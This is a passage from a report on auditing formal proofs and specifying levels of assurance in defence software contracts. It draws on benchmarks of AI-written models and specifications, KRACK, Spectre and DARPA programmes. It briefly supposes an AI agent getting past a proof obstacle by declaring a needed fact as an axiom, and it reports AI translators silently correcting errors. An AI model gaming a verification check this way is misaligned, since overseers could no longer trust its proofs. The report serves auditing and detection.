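2. Does the specification say what the users wanted?
3. Do the assumptions hold where the system operates?
4. What is in the trusted base?

The auditor can answer all four questions without reading the proof. It is enough to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and the code around the verified part, which are usually much shorter.

### Does the model match the running code?

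Many proofs are about a model that a person or an AI wrote after reading the code, and the proof checker never examines the code itself.

*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, published by SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers, describes an example in which Claude was asked to model etcd. This data store keeps copies on several servers and uses a protocol called Raft to make them agree. The model passed its syntax checks and ran in a model checker, but Claude had essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper and added very little specific to etcd. A proof about that model would have confirmed what researchers already knew about Raft, and etcd's users would have learned almost nothing from it.

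To measure how common this is, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, collected eleven pieces of real system code, the largest 5,360 lines long. An AI has to model each one in TLA+, a language for describing a system's states and the steps between them. The benchmark then scores the model on syntax, whether it runs, whether it conforms to the real code, and whether it obeys rules the system should always follow. When the team tested newer language models in 2026, most scored close to 100% on syntax, but the average score was about 46% on conformance and 41% on the rules.

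Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, another system that coordinates servers, shows what low conformance means. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and the model got two steps wrong:

- When a server changes its vote, ZooKeeper overwrites the old one. The model kept both, so a later count could include a vote that the server had withdrawn.
- When a server in election round 1 receives a message from round 2, ZooKeeper first moves the server to round 2 and then processes the message. The model refused the message, so it never reached a state that the real system enters in every election.

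If a model permits behaviour that the real system doesn't have, it usually produces false alarms, errors that nobody can reproduce on the real system. Leaving out real behaviour is more dangerous because the proof may succeed even though the code can break the rule in a state the model never reaches.

The 46% comes from language models working without an agent's tools, and agents now do much better. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records what the real program does and repairs its model of the program until the model permits every recorded step. An agent could pass this test with a model that permits everything, so Specula also runs a model checker, which rejects models that can reach forbidden states. According to SIGOPS, Specula gets full marks on SysMoBench for both conformance and the rules. It also found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced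 every one in the real code.

An auditor can use the same test, called trace validation. The engineers add logging to the program, run it, and split the log into steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. A tool then checks whether the model permits each step. A mismatch shows which action is wrong in the model. But a perfect score covers only what the program did during the recorded runs. In one run on a lock from the Asterinas operating system, the program never performed one of the lock's operations, so the run provided no evidence about it. The auditor should therefore ask for the number of recorded steps for each action and treat a zero as a failure.

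There is an easier method for a routine that just turns an input into an output. Tolmach and Klaus suggest compiling the model into a program, running it and the original on the same generated inputs, and comparing the results. They also prefer a mechanical translator to an AI one, because fixing a faulty rule in the translator corrects every program translated with that rule.

A correct model can also become outdated as the code changes. The etcd project has its own TLA+ model, but Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) reports that it is out of date. Antithesis, a testing company, used Claude Fable 5.2 to write new models of etcd's Raft library and a similar one from HashiCorp. The company refined the models until it could prove the main safety properties and every test run matched the model. The team had to fix bugs in the libraries to get there, so the proofs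 apply to the repaired designs, not to the version a customer has installed. The audit report should name the exact version of the code that the model matches.

For proofs about compiled programs, like those from Anthropic and DeepMind, the auditor has to check the model of the processor instead.

### Does the specification say what the users wanted?

Changing the type of one variable can turn a false claim into a theorem. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. One of the inputs claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. This is false, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ, or 45. A system called Kimina translated it like this:

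```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), so the powers of three are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none is 5. The condition `h` can therefore never be true, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Lean would accept a proof of this theorem, or of the same theorem ending in 52. When Kimina received the correct version, with 45, it correctly made x a real number.

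The same thing can happen in a contract for code. Suppose one clause of the precondition for the message-copy routine requires R ≥ 300, and another clause 40 lines later requires R ≤ 256. No call can satisfy both, so a tool can prove anything about the routine, including that it never reads past the end of the message. If verified code calls the routine, the mistake will show up there, because the tool can't prove that the call meets the precondition. If the messages come straight from a radio, no proof will fail, so verification won't reveal the mistake.

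Cornish and colleagues altered 12,784 correct reasoning steps, making nearly all of them false, and had eight AI systems translate both versions. The four systems trained specifically for translation often turned a false step into a provable theorem, and the one that handled correct steps best usually did this most. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it much less. Human experts found a similar pattern in *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, judging the translation unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. Often the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the system had silently corrected it. A contractor who uses AI to formalise written requirements should expect the same silent corrections, which would hide mistakes that reviewers need to see.

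*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 that translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of all the translations as faithful. (Tolmach and Klaus give these figures as 89.5% and 60.5%.) People then reviewed the 67 translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Letting the agents see Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed translations by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from translations the judges rejected.

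One of the errors came from a definition in Lean's mathematics library, which shows why anyone reading a theorem has to read its definitions too. The textbook statement was that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean translation but does not contain the identity. Lean also defines any number divided by zero as zero. A theorem about the average delay of a set of messages could therefore cover an empty set and give its average delay as zero.

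Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. One of the judges accepted 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An AI reviewer found only four real errors in the 54 rejected translations. But it had missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues tested it against human reviewers, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations.

Better translations also make an AI judge's warnings less useful. Let *e* be the share of translations that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong ones that the judge misses, and *f* the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

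*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

Suppose a check misses 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, the figure falls to 8%. An auditor who gets 11 false alarms for every real error will soon stop reading the rejections, so it's better to use tests that produce a concrete example of the error.

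*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) is such a test for software. It asks AI agents to write specifications for 581 programming-competition problems in Verus, the verification tool for Rust. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% right, and two other leading models got 51.1% and 57.8%. One of those two, GPT-5.3-Codex, wrote correct Python programs for 153 of 187 problems it couldn't specify correctly. When it judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. Today's models would probably do better on all these measures, but the kinds of mistake are still worth knowing. The paper illustrates them with a routine that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, and returns −1 if the number is absent. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1.

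| Mistake in the specification | Example | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes a valid input | Requires each number to be larger than the one before | Succeeds, but doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers |
| Allows an invalid input | Doesn't require the list to be sorted | Fails for an ordinary search routine |
| Forbids a correct result | Doesn't allow −1 | Fails for a correct routine |
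| Allows a wrong result | Accepts position 3 for the number 20 | Succeeds for a faulty routine |

Engineers will notice when a proof fails. Excluding a valid input or allowing a wrong result is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds.

To catch all four mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into a program and ran it on examples. The program had to accept valid inputs and correct results, and reject invalid inputs and wrong results. Many of the examples came from competitors who had tried to break each other's programs. GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to be right 77% of the time when tested only on examples that a specification should accept, but 58% when the tests also included examples it should reject. Ordinary test suites consist mostly of inputs with their correct results, so contractors tend to have plenty of examples to accept. An auditor should ask specifically for examples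 that the specification should reject.

A proof that passes the verifier is weak evidence that its contract is right. *VerusEval* (2026) collected thousands of AI-written contracts that Verus had accepted together with their proofs. Only 42.3% of them went through three further checks of their meaning without being flagged. Some flags may be false, because one check compares the contract with a reference that can itself be wrong.

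### When nobody has a specification

Mike Dodds of Galois argues that these checks usually can't be applied, because most systems have no specification. He thinks a useful specification needs a clear boundary, general agreement and simple mathematics, and has to stay much the same when the system changes. Few systems meet those conditions. Most instead have design documents, slides (very common in the US government, he says), stories about what users want to do, and the old program itself, whose every quirk somebody may depend on. These sources are informal, and nothing guarantees that they are consistent.

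One reply is that memory safety and other general properties need almost no specification. Dodds himself calls Rust's guarantee against memory errors a simple specification, and the Anthropic and Theorem proofs cover software that nobody had specified. A team replacing an old component can also require the new one to give the same results, except on a list of known bugs.

That reply justifies a lot of verification, but it doesn't support the claim that a whole mission-planning system is "correct", because only the system's owners can specify how its logic should work.

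Dodds's argument suggests asking where the specification came from whenever an auditor sees a claim of functional correctness. If an AI derived it from the code, the proof may show only that the code does what it does. Specula's work on MongoDB shows how much this can matter. Under the textbook rule for Raft, a server reports data as committed only after a majority of the servers have saved it to disk. MongoDB can be configured to report it sooner, when a majority have it only in memory. Specula inferred from the project's history that this was deliberate and wrote the weaker rule into its specification. That is right for checking MongoDB against its developers' intentions, but a navy whose ship might lose power to every server at once would want the textbook rule, and the AI could not have learned that from the code.

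### Do the assumptions hold where the system operates?

In October 2017, researchers published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. According to Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the attack could completely remove the privacy WPA2 was supposed to provide, even though other researchers had proved parts of the protocol secure.

When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called a handshake, and agree on a new encryption key. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that a proof from 2005 had shown that this key stays secret. The device then encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits, which it computes from the key and a packet number. The packet number must never repeat with the same key. If it does, two packets P₁ and P₂ get the same stream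 S, and someone listening can cancel it out:

(P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂,

where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If the attacker knows or can guess P₁, P₂ follows.

The attack makes packet numbers repeat. When a device receives the third message, it installs the key and replies with the fourth. If the fourth doesn't arrive, the access point resends the third. An attacker in radio range can block the fourth message. Many devices responded to the repeated third message by reinstalling the same key and restarting the packet numbers.

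The attacker never learned the key, so the 2005 proof still held. A separate proof about the encryption also held, because it assumed that packet numbers never repeat. The flaw was in the rule for when to install the key, and no proof covered the handshake and the encryption together. Manufacturers responded with patches. *Countering the Kracks Caused by Cracking the Counters* (2020) then modeled the handshake, the encryption and the repeated messages together. It reproduced the attacks in this model and used an automated prover to show that some of the patches block them.

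An auditor could look for this kind of gap by listing every assumption, what guarantees it, and the evidence for that guarantee. For the encryption, the list would include the assumption that no packet number repeats with the same key. The handshake is supposed to guarantee this, but the auditor would have found no evidence that it did. The auditor could then easily test it by sending the third handshake message twice and checking whether the packet numbers start again.

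The assumption is often about ordinary software next to the verified part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

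Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. A lost packet could leave a server permanently without an update, and a repeated one could overwrite a newer value with an older one. In Verdi, unverified code turned each request into a line of text. When the researchers put a line break and a second command inside a request, the server answered later requests with the wrong data. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, so a system could meet it and still make the same $100 transfer twice.

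Fonseca and colleagues also searched for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. They spent more than eight months on the work and found none, although similar unverified systems had many. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, though the sample is small and all three systems were research prototypes. Auditors can therefore start with the kinds of code that were faulty, namely the connecting code, specifications and scripts, which typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. The researchers built a toolkit that focuses on testing these parts, for example by losing and repeating packets, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The systems' developers had fixed six bugs by the time the paper was published.

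A buyer can learn even less from a proof of a protocol about other people's implementations of that protocol. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that code is only as solid as the assumptions of the people who wrote it. Researchers had proved Raft correct years earlier, but Antithesis still found bugs in every major implementation it tested.

### What is in the trusted base?

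A mistake in the trusted base can make a proof worthless even though the proof itself stays the same. The main parts of the base to check are the verification tool, the axioms, any translation before or after the verified part, and the hardware.

Two of the bugs in IronFleet's verification tools could make them report that an incorrect program had passed. Incompatible libraries caused one, and the other occurred when the operating system sent a signal to one of the tools at the wrong moment. A quick test is to give the contractor's build system a false theorem, such as 1 = 2, and check that it reports a failure.

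The Csmith study of compilers shows what can go wrong before and after the verified part. Some of the bugs it found in CompCert were in the front end, which read the C program and prepared it for the verified stages. At the other end, CompCert sometimes put a number such as −44,432 into a PowerPC instruction field that holds only −32,768 to 32,767, because its model of the processor lacked that limit. The assembler, which produces the final machine code, rejected the instruction. Regehr's team tried for about six years of processor time to make a later version of CompCert produce wrong code, but failed. CompCert's developers have since extended the verified part to include the parser.

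Spectre, a flaw in processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018, is harder to deal with. Consider this code, in which an outsider chooses i:

```
if i < R:
    y = table[64 * in[i]]
```

The check makes the read of `in[i]` safe, and a verification tool can prove it. But to save time, a modern processor predicts the result of the check and runs the next instructions without waiting for it. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. An attacker can send many valid values of `i`, so that the processor predicts the check will pass, and then send one that points to a secret byte. The processor reads that byte and uses it to choose which part of the table to read. It then discards `y`, but that part of the table stays in its fast memory, the cache. By timing later reads, the attacker can find out which part it was and work out the byte.

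The proof of memory safety is still true because it relies on a model in which instructions run one at a time and the processor makes no wrong guesses. The flaw is in the hardware, at a lower level than the proof describes. Chip makers and compiler developers have since added ways to stop the processor from running ahead at dangerous points, which can slow programs down. Researchers have also built tools that check programs against a model that includes the guessing. seL4's proof of confidentiality still leaves out timing. If a processor will run secret and untrusted software side by side, the auditor should ask which protections are switched on and have someone try the known attacks on that exact processor. Spectre matters much less on a computer that runs only one trusted program and accepts no outside code.

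Axioms are much easier to audit. In Lean, the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the proof depends on. If the proof has a gap marked with the placeholder `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. If an AI agent got past a difficulty by declaring L ≤ R as an axiom, the list includes that too. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes an AI system that formalises research mathematics, reports that two of its results need no axioms beyond Lean's kernel. A contractor might report axioms in the same way. In solver-based tools, an auditor can find most of the assumed facts by searching the code for keywords such as `assume` in Verus.

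### The auditor's checklist

These checks are in rough order of cost, so that a bad proof fails early:

1. **List the axioms and assumptions.** Each one needs a reason and the name of someone responsible for it. A proof with a gap goes straight back to the contractor.
2. **Prove that the preconditions can be satisfied.** For the message-copy routine, R = 19 and L = 19 with two separate blocks of memory would do. One example is not enough, because a contract could permit that message and no other. Use real messages of every type the equipment handles, and include malformed ones if the routine is supposed to reject them.
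3. **Compare the model and the program on the same inputs.** Count the cases for each action, and include lost, repeated and badly timed messages.
4. **Plant bugs and confirm that the proof fails.** Removing the check against R from the copy routine should produce a counterexample like R = 19 and L = 20.
5. **Have a person read the theorem.** It should be someone who knows how the equipment works in the field, with a specialist to explain the notation.

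For each planted bug, the auditor should ask for a counterexample or, as in DeepMind's Signal test, a proof that the altered program is insecure. If people outside the project choose 20 bugs and the proof catches all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 86% of bugs of that kind, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. To be equally confident that it would catch at least 95% of them, the auditor would need the proof to catch all of about 60 planted bugs.

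Before anyone explains the theorem, the user should write down the five or ten failures they fear most. The specialist then has to point to the part of the theorem that rules out each one. The theorem won't rule out some of them, and for those the contractor must either extend it or state in writing that the proof doesn't cover them. If the theorem and its definitions are too long for two people to read in about a week, the contractor should supply a shorter top-level theorem and prove that it follows from the long one.

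## Choose a level of assurance and write it into a contract

An auditor can check only the evidence a contractor hands over, so the buyer has to specify that evidence before signing. Asking for "formal methods" is too vague, since type-checking alone would qualify. In *Provable Security*, a talk on 11 May, Shull (2026) proposed a more precise scale of five "ratcheting levels" of assurance. Shull leads advanced computing and software in the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Under his scheme, a programme can start with cheap, mostly automatic methods and move up where the risk justifies the cost.

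### The five levels

At level 1 the contractor delivers a description of the system's architecture, extracted from the software by a tool. It lists the programs, each program's rights and the connections between programs. Shull compares this to getting the true building plans. The buyer can rerun the tool on the delivered software, then operate the system for a few days and record every connection it opens. Any connection missing from the list is grounds for rejecting the delivery. The buyer can also add a hidden debugging port to a test copy and see whether the tool finds it.

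Level 2 ("Lock the front door, and all doors", in Shull's slogan) adds a description of every valid input at every interface, in a form that a parser generator can read. The buyer checks the described interfaces against the level 1 list, replays recorded traffic to confirm that the software accepts it, and then sends altered messages. The contract must also require the software to reject every input that the description doesn't allow, because the description alone doesn't block anything.

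Level 3 is a certificate of memory safety for each module and for the whole program. The whole program needs one because a bad write in an unsafe module can corrupt a safe module's data. For Rust, the contractor would list every unsafe block and show why it does no harm. For SPARK or annotated C, the contractor would deliver a tool report with no unproved checks. The buyer rebuilds the program, reruns the tool and searches for unsafe blocks or assumed facts that aren't on the list. Shull summarises this level as "No data corruption, no data leakage", but memory safety doesn't guarantee that much, so the phrase is unsuitable for a contract.

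At level 4, the contractor proves stated properties, such as "every command that reaches the aircraft came from a logged-in operator". The contractor delivers each property in English and in formal notation, along with the model, the proofs, and evidence that the model matches the code. To check this work, the buyer compares the model and the code on the same inputs, plants bugs, and has a user read the theorem. The contract should name the properties, because otherwise the contractor can choose easy ones.

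Level 5 requires a specification of everything the component should do, a proof that the code meets it, and a proof of security against a defined threat model. The buyer repeats the level 4 checks and can also hire a red team, giving it exactly the powers that the threat model allows. If the team breaks in, either an assumption is false or the theorem doesn't cover what the buyer wanted. Level 5 suits small components with a well-understood job.

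Shull also identifies a natural boundary for lightweight methods and thinks many programmes could benefit from them. Levels 1 to 3 best fit the description of lightweight methods, since tools automate most of the work and nearly every system can use the same requirements. From level 4 upwards, someone has to decide what each system must never do. None of the levels mentions isolation, so a buyer who wants partitions has to ask for them separately, for example as a level 4 property.

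A week before the talk, DARPA published a request for information called "Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods" (DARPA-SN-26-71). According to Cleat's *RFI* (2026), the agency wanted tools and practices for graduated levels of resilience that account for the mission, the cost and the system's life cycle. Replies were due by 12 June. DARPA does not appear to have published a summary of them or a final set of levels since. The buyer and supplier could therefore interpret "level 3" in a contract differently, so the buyer should write the requirement out in full.

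### Choosing levels for a drone ground station

Suppose the Army is buying a ground station where operators plan a drone's route, watch its video and send it commands. The sizes and losses in this example are invented. A proof costs about $570 a line, assuming the seL4 team's pace and a specialist who costs $250,000 a year. Rewriting old C code costs $1,000 a line, according to the industry estimate that Wallach cites.

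| Component | Lines | Worst likely result of a flaw | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that separates the partitions | Reused | An attacker gets from one component into all the others | 5, ready-made |
| Command gate, which decides what reaches the aircraft | 3,000 | An attacker flies the drone | 5 |
| Radio message handling | 5,000 | Forged or malformed messages reach the gate | 4 |
| Route checker | 1,000 | The drone enters forbidden airspace | 4 |
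| Status panel | 2,000 | The operator misreads the drone's position or weapons | 4 |
| Route planner | 40,000 | The drone flies a poor route | 3 if new, 2 if old |
| Map and video display | 150,000 | The operator sees a false picture | 2, in its own partition |
| Maintenance log | 30,000 | Technicians lose records | 2, in its own partition |

An attacker who controls the command gate can crash or steal a $30 million aircraft. If the chance of this happening through a coding flaw is 10% over the station's life, the expected loss is $3 million. Proving the gate's 3,000 lines of code costs about $1.7 million, so the proof is worth buying if it removes more than 57% of that risk.

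Proving the route planner correct would cost about $23 million. The engineers can instead add a small route checker, which tests whether each leg of a finished route stays out of forbidden airspace, and prove the checker correct for $570,000. The station sends only routes that the checker accepts, so the planner can be as complicated as its developers like. Writing a new planner in Rust adds little to the price. Rewriting an existing planner of 40,000 lines of old C in Rust would cost $40 million, and with the checker in place, that money would be better spent elsewhere.

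The display is the hardest choice. A false picture could lead an operator to fire on the wrong target, but a proof would cost about $85 million, and nobody has an exact specification for a good map. A compromise is to add a separate status panel that shows only the most important values, such as position, altitude and whether the weapons are armed, and takes them directly from authenticated messages. The video would remain unproved, and the manager should record who accepted that risk.

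Even the harmless-looking maintenance log needs its own partition and a full description of its inputs, because one of the HACMS attacks came through a maintenance device.

A proof of the command gate gives little assurance if the video software can overwrite the gate's memory, so the team should choose the kernel and the processor first. If they use seL4, the processor should be 64-bit Arm, the only type on which seL4 both has its security proofs and can host the Linux system that the video software needs.

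These prices are for proofs written by hand. Anthropic's work on 123 libraries suggests that AI has made proofs cheaper, so the manager should ask for a new quote before ruling out a higher level of assurance.

### What to put in the contract

For the command gate, the central clause might read:

> With each release, the contractor shall deliver the source code, the build scripts, the theorem in Annex A with its definitions, a proof of that theorem, and a list of every assumption with the name of the person responsible for it. The government will accept the release only if it can rebuild the software and check the proof on its own computers, and the proof fails for each of 20 faults the government plants.

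The words "with each release" matter because the software will keep changing. The department's newer rules for buying software, which more than 80 programmes follow, require contractors to deliver a working version at least once a year. A proof checked only at first acceptance would soon describe an old version. Amazon had the same problem with s2n, its library for encrypting internet traffic. *Formal Methods at Scale*, by Dodds, Launchbury and Magill, reports that Amazon's computers rerun the proofs on every change, and code that fails cannot enter production. Many of those proofs rerun without human help, which the article considers essential because ordinary engineers can't repair them.

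The government also needs the right to use the specifications and proofs and to pass them to another company. Otherwise only the original contractor could change the gate without losing the proof. In answers to bidders for its own trials, DARPA (2025) similarly asks for unlimited rights to the documentation and lessons learned, though not to the contractor's proprietary system, and marks down tools that require every user to buy a licence.

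Agreeing a price is harder. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* describes two theorems about one of Amazon's cryptographic libraries, one covering a fixed set of key sizes and the other covering any size. Although they looked almost the same, the second took nearly as much work again. Galois adds that a few tricky lines often account for most of the cost, and nobody can tell beforehand which lines. A contractor who has to quote a fixed price for level 4 or 5 will therefore either add a large margin or look for a weaker theorem. It is better to pay for a short first stage, in which the contractor writes the theorem and proves the routine that looks hardest, and then agree a price for the rest. Levels 1 to 3 are predictable enough for a fixed price.

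The list of assumptions needs as much attention as the theorem. For Amazon's library, Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the proofs really meant. Caveats tend to disappear as the result passes from engineers to executives to the press office, until the company announces that its system has no bugs. When someone finds a bug three months later, the customer feels cheated. If both sides have signed the list, they can check whether the bug falls within the work the contractor agreed to do.

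The contract still has to cover flaws outside the proof's scope. The National Academies recommend that software contracts include support for the system's expected lifetime, with agreed terms for fixing vulnerabilities.

### The Senate's order and the department's strategy

A manager could put these clauses into a contract today, but few probably will without encouragement from above. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to provide it by directing the Secretary of Defense to develop a "comprehensive strategy" for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production across the department. The order is in the committee's report on the annual defence bill, which the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* dates to 15 July 2025. Such reports don't have the force of law, though departments usually follow them.

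Ten months later, Shull presented a strategy that was still marked "pre-decisional". It has three pillars:

- Find out what formal methods cost and achieve in real defence purchases.
- Fit them into the automated builds and tests that software teams already use.
- Give companies reasons to adopt them, and define deliverables that a contract can require.

The department does not appear to have published a final version since.

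For the third pillar, officials met the chief technology officers of defence companies in 2024 and 2025. All who took part supported stricter standards for cyber resilience and demonstrations of a "cyber resiliency block upgrade", presumably a package of security improvements for an existing system. They have a sensible motive, since a company that pays for proofs can lose a bid to one that doesn't, unless the rules bind both. But supporting a standard in a meeting doesn't commit a company to anything, and the government would probably pay most of the bill.

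Shull then asked how the government would describe the requirements for such an upgrade, monitor progress and know whether the work had succeeded. A contract has to cover all three, so the department's strategy still lacked the part that managers need most.

### The Capstone projects and the Accelerator

Evidence for the first pillar is supposed to come mainly from two sets of trials. In the Capstone projects, DARPA and the armed services share the cost of applying formal methods to equipment in use. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* lists resilience, cost, time and required expertise as the things these projects will measure. The Accelerator pays for smaller projects of the same kind, at up to $3 million each, according to GrantExec's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*. Both will contribute to a best practices guide for other programmes.

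| Effort | Timetable | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|
| Capstone on the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone | About 24 months, announced in June 2025 | No results |
| Capstones with the Army, the Navy and NASA | Fisher expected them to start by August 2025 | No results; Shull dates the Capstones 2025 to 2028 |
| Accelerator | 18 months from about December 2025, with the first red-team test around March 2026 | No results |
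| Best practices guide | Accelerator teams deliver chapters 30 days after their projects end | Still in preparation in May 2026 |

Fisher told Breaking Defense that NASA is taking part as a stand-in for the Space Force. On this timetable, the first projects end in about June 2027, so the lack of results is not a sign of failure. But a manager who signs a contract before then will have to do without the finished guide. DARPA circulated a draft for bidders in early 2025. DARPA asked readers whether someone with no expertise in formal methods could use the draft to write a plan and, according to HigherGov, how much time, cost and effort the approach would add.

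The Accelerator's design has several strengths. Each team must pair a defence contractor with a separate tool developer, and a government red team tests the system before and after the work. DARPA won't accept a contractor's earlier red-team results in place of these tests. In the first test, the red team uses ordinary commercial tools as well as the formal ones, so DARPA can compare what each kind finds.

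The second test will be harder to interpret. After the first one, the contractor tries to fix the flaws that the red team reported, and any competent programmer can fix a flaw once they know where it is. A drop in the number of flaws would therefore be weak evidence that formal methods helped. The red team could solve this by keeping some of its findings secret. Suppose it finds 20 memory errors and reports ten. Ordinary patching would fix those ten and leave most of the rest, whereas a proof of memory safety would require the contractor to remove all 20. The number of unreported errors that remain is a much better measure of what the proof added. The red team would have to reveal those errors before the software entered service.

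### What the Reaper can show about harder systems

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone made by General Atomics. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says it was chosen because both its technology and the organisation around it presented lower barriers than usual. A typical software upgrade for an older weapon needs 12 to 18 months of testing. The main hope is to save time with DARPA's tools, which are meant to let some of that work happen while engineers are still writing the software. The tools build models from existing source code and produce documents that help a system get permission to operate and a certificate of airworthiness.

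Starting with an easy system is sensible for a first attempt, but it makes success less informative. Suppose a manager thinks the tools are equally likely to work on most weapons or only on easy ones, and that the Reaper project has a 90% chance of success in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. A success would raise the probability that the tools work on most weapons from 50% to just 53%, while a failure would lower it to 33%.

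The project can still produce figures that other programmes with similar source code can use, if engineers record the hours they spend extracting the architecture, describing each interface and repairing each proof. The hours spent obtaining the source code, winning over staff and persuading certifiers will be a much less reliable guide. A ship whose software comes from 15 suppliers, some of them out of business, could have far more trouble with those tasks than with the proofs. DARPA should publish the hours for each task separately and choose at least one later Capstone because it is hard.

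### The evidence on cost

In slides, Shull claims more than 20 successful transitions of DARPA's technology to the department's acquisition programmes, but doesn't name the programmes, define success or say how many attempts failed. In a study that DARPA had requested, the National Academies reported in 2025 that the use of formal methods in the department's systems "was not visible to the committee". The committee thought there might be some use in classified settings. Another possible explanation is that "transition" often means handing over a tool, not using it in a finished weapon. DARPA writes that many of its tools have moved to the services for "further maturation and operational use", which covers both. A buyer should ask how many of those programmes still run a proof when their code changes.

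The department's acquisition office also assessed a product purchase that used formal methods in 2025. Shull reports that the office found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but the slides give no figures and don't name the product. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from formal methods and how much from a good team or an easy product.

Companies publish more detail, though mostly about speed. Amazon's verified access-control software handles more than a billion requests a second for over 200 services, according to the National Academies. At that scale, answering requests three times as fast could plausibly save enough computing time to pay for the proof. The same speedup would save no noticeable computing time at a ground station that handles ten commands a second. Microsoft's Hyper-V software, which runs virtual machines, also performed better after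 the company added a verified parser. Neither example includes the cost of verification.

The software in the National Academies' success stories was also critical, heavily used and mostly fairly small, which may not be true of a weapons programme's software. Heavy use spreads the cost of a proof. A $1.7 million proof would add $1,700 to the price of each ground station if the Army bought 1,000, but $85,000 if it bought only 20. That is a reason to prove components that several programmes can share, such as a kernel or an encryption library, before anything specific to one weapon.

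The department knows its evidence is limited. Shull's next step for the first pillar is to choose measures for comparing formal methods with other ways of improving security. Without that comparison, a manager could not tell whether to buy a proof or more testing, even with a detailed account of costs.

### Why buyers hesitate

Shull lists four obstacles:

- Government and industry have too few people with the right skills.
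- Formal methods need special tools, and verification experts have to coordinate closely with the developers.
- No clear policy recognises or rewards adoption.
- People wrongly believe that the cost and delay are prohibitive.

As a quick remedy for the shortage of experts, the National Academies suggest that DARPA pay formal methods engineers to join a small number of programmes, choose suitable components and build them. Somebody would still have to maintain the proofs after the engineers leave. The committee also wants training for the people who buy software, because they need to specify levels of assurance and judge the evidence.

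The promised savings depend on certifiers having a policy for accepting proofs, so the lack of one could do more damage than it seems to. Galois describes a maker of high-assurance systems that had no interest in better correctness but badly wanted relief from compliance testing, for which its engineers had to write millions of tests by hand. If certifiers accepted a proof in place of some of those tests, the company would have a good reason to pay for one. But certification rules often demand particular kinds of testing, and unless those rules change, the company has to pay for both the proof and the tests. A manager counting on a faster test cycle should get the certifier's written agreement before signing the contract.

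The department is still trying to find out what formal methods cost, so it is too early to call the fear of high costs a misconception. Oren Edwards, the Air Force's chief engineer for the Reaper and similar drones, argues more carefully that formal methods do require investment, but that government and commercial tools keep showing that a programme can benefit without first spending massive amounts. He said this when the Reaper project was announced, so he could not have based it on the project's results.

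Galois, which sells formal methods, thinks buyers who decline them are mostly rational. A proof project often delivers little until the main theorem is finished, while a few more tests may find bugs this week. Many projects have hardly any tests or code review, and it is hard to tell such a customer that a proof is the best use of the money. Some vehicle and aircraft makers have also accepted a certain number of bugs because the bugs don't affect their sales.

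Fisher responds to that last point that past experience is a poor guide to a future war. An enemy who had found a way into American weapons would save it for a conflict, so the absence of a disastrous attack so far is weak evidence that the weapons are secure. The National Academies add that military systems may spend years in service before an enemy attacks them, so even simple bugs can survive until combat. Commercial software faces attacks every day, so its makers soon learn of their mistakes. A defence contractor that has "priced in" its bugs has probably estimated their cost from peacetime experience.

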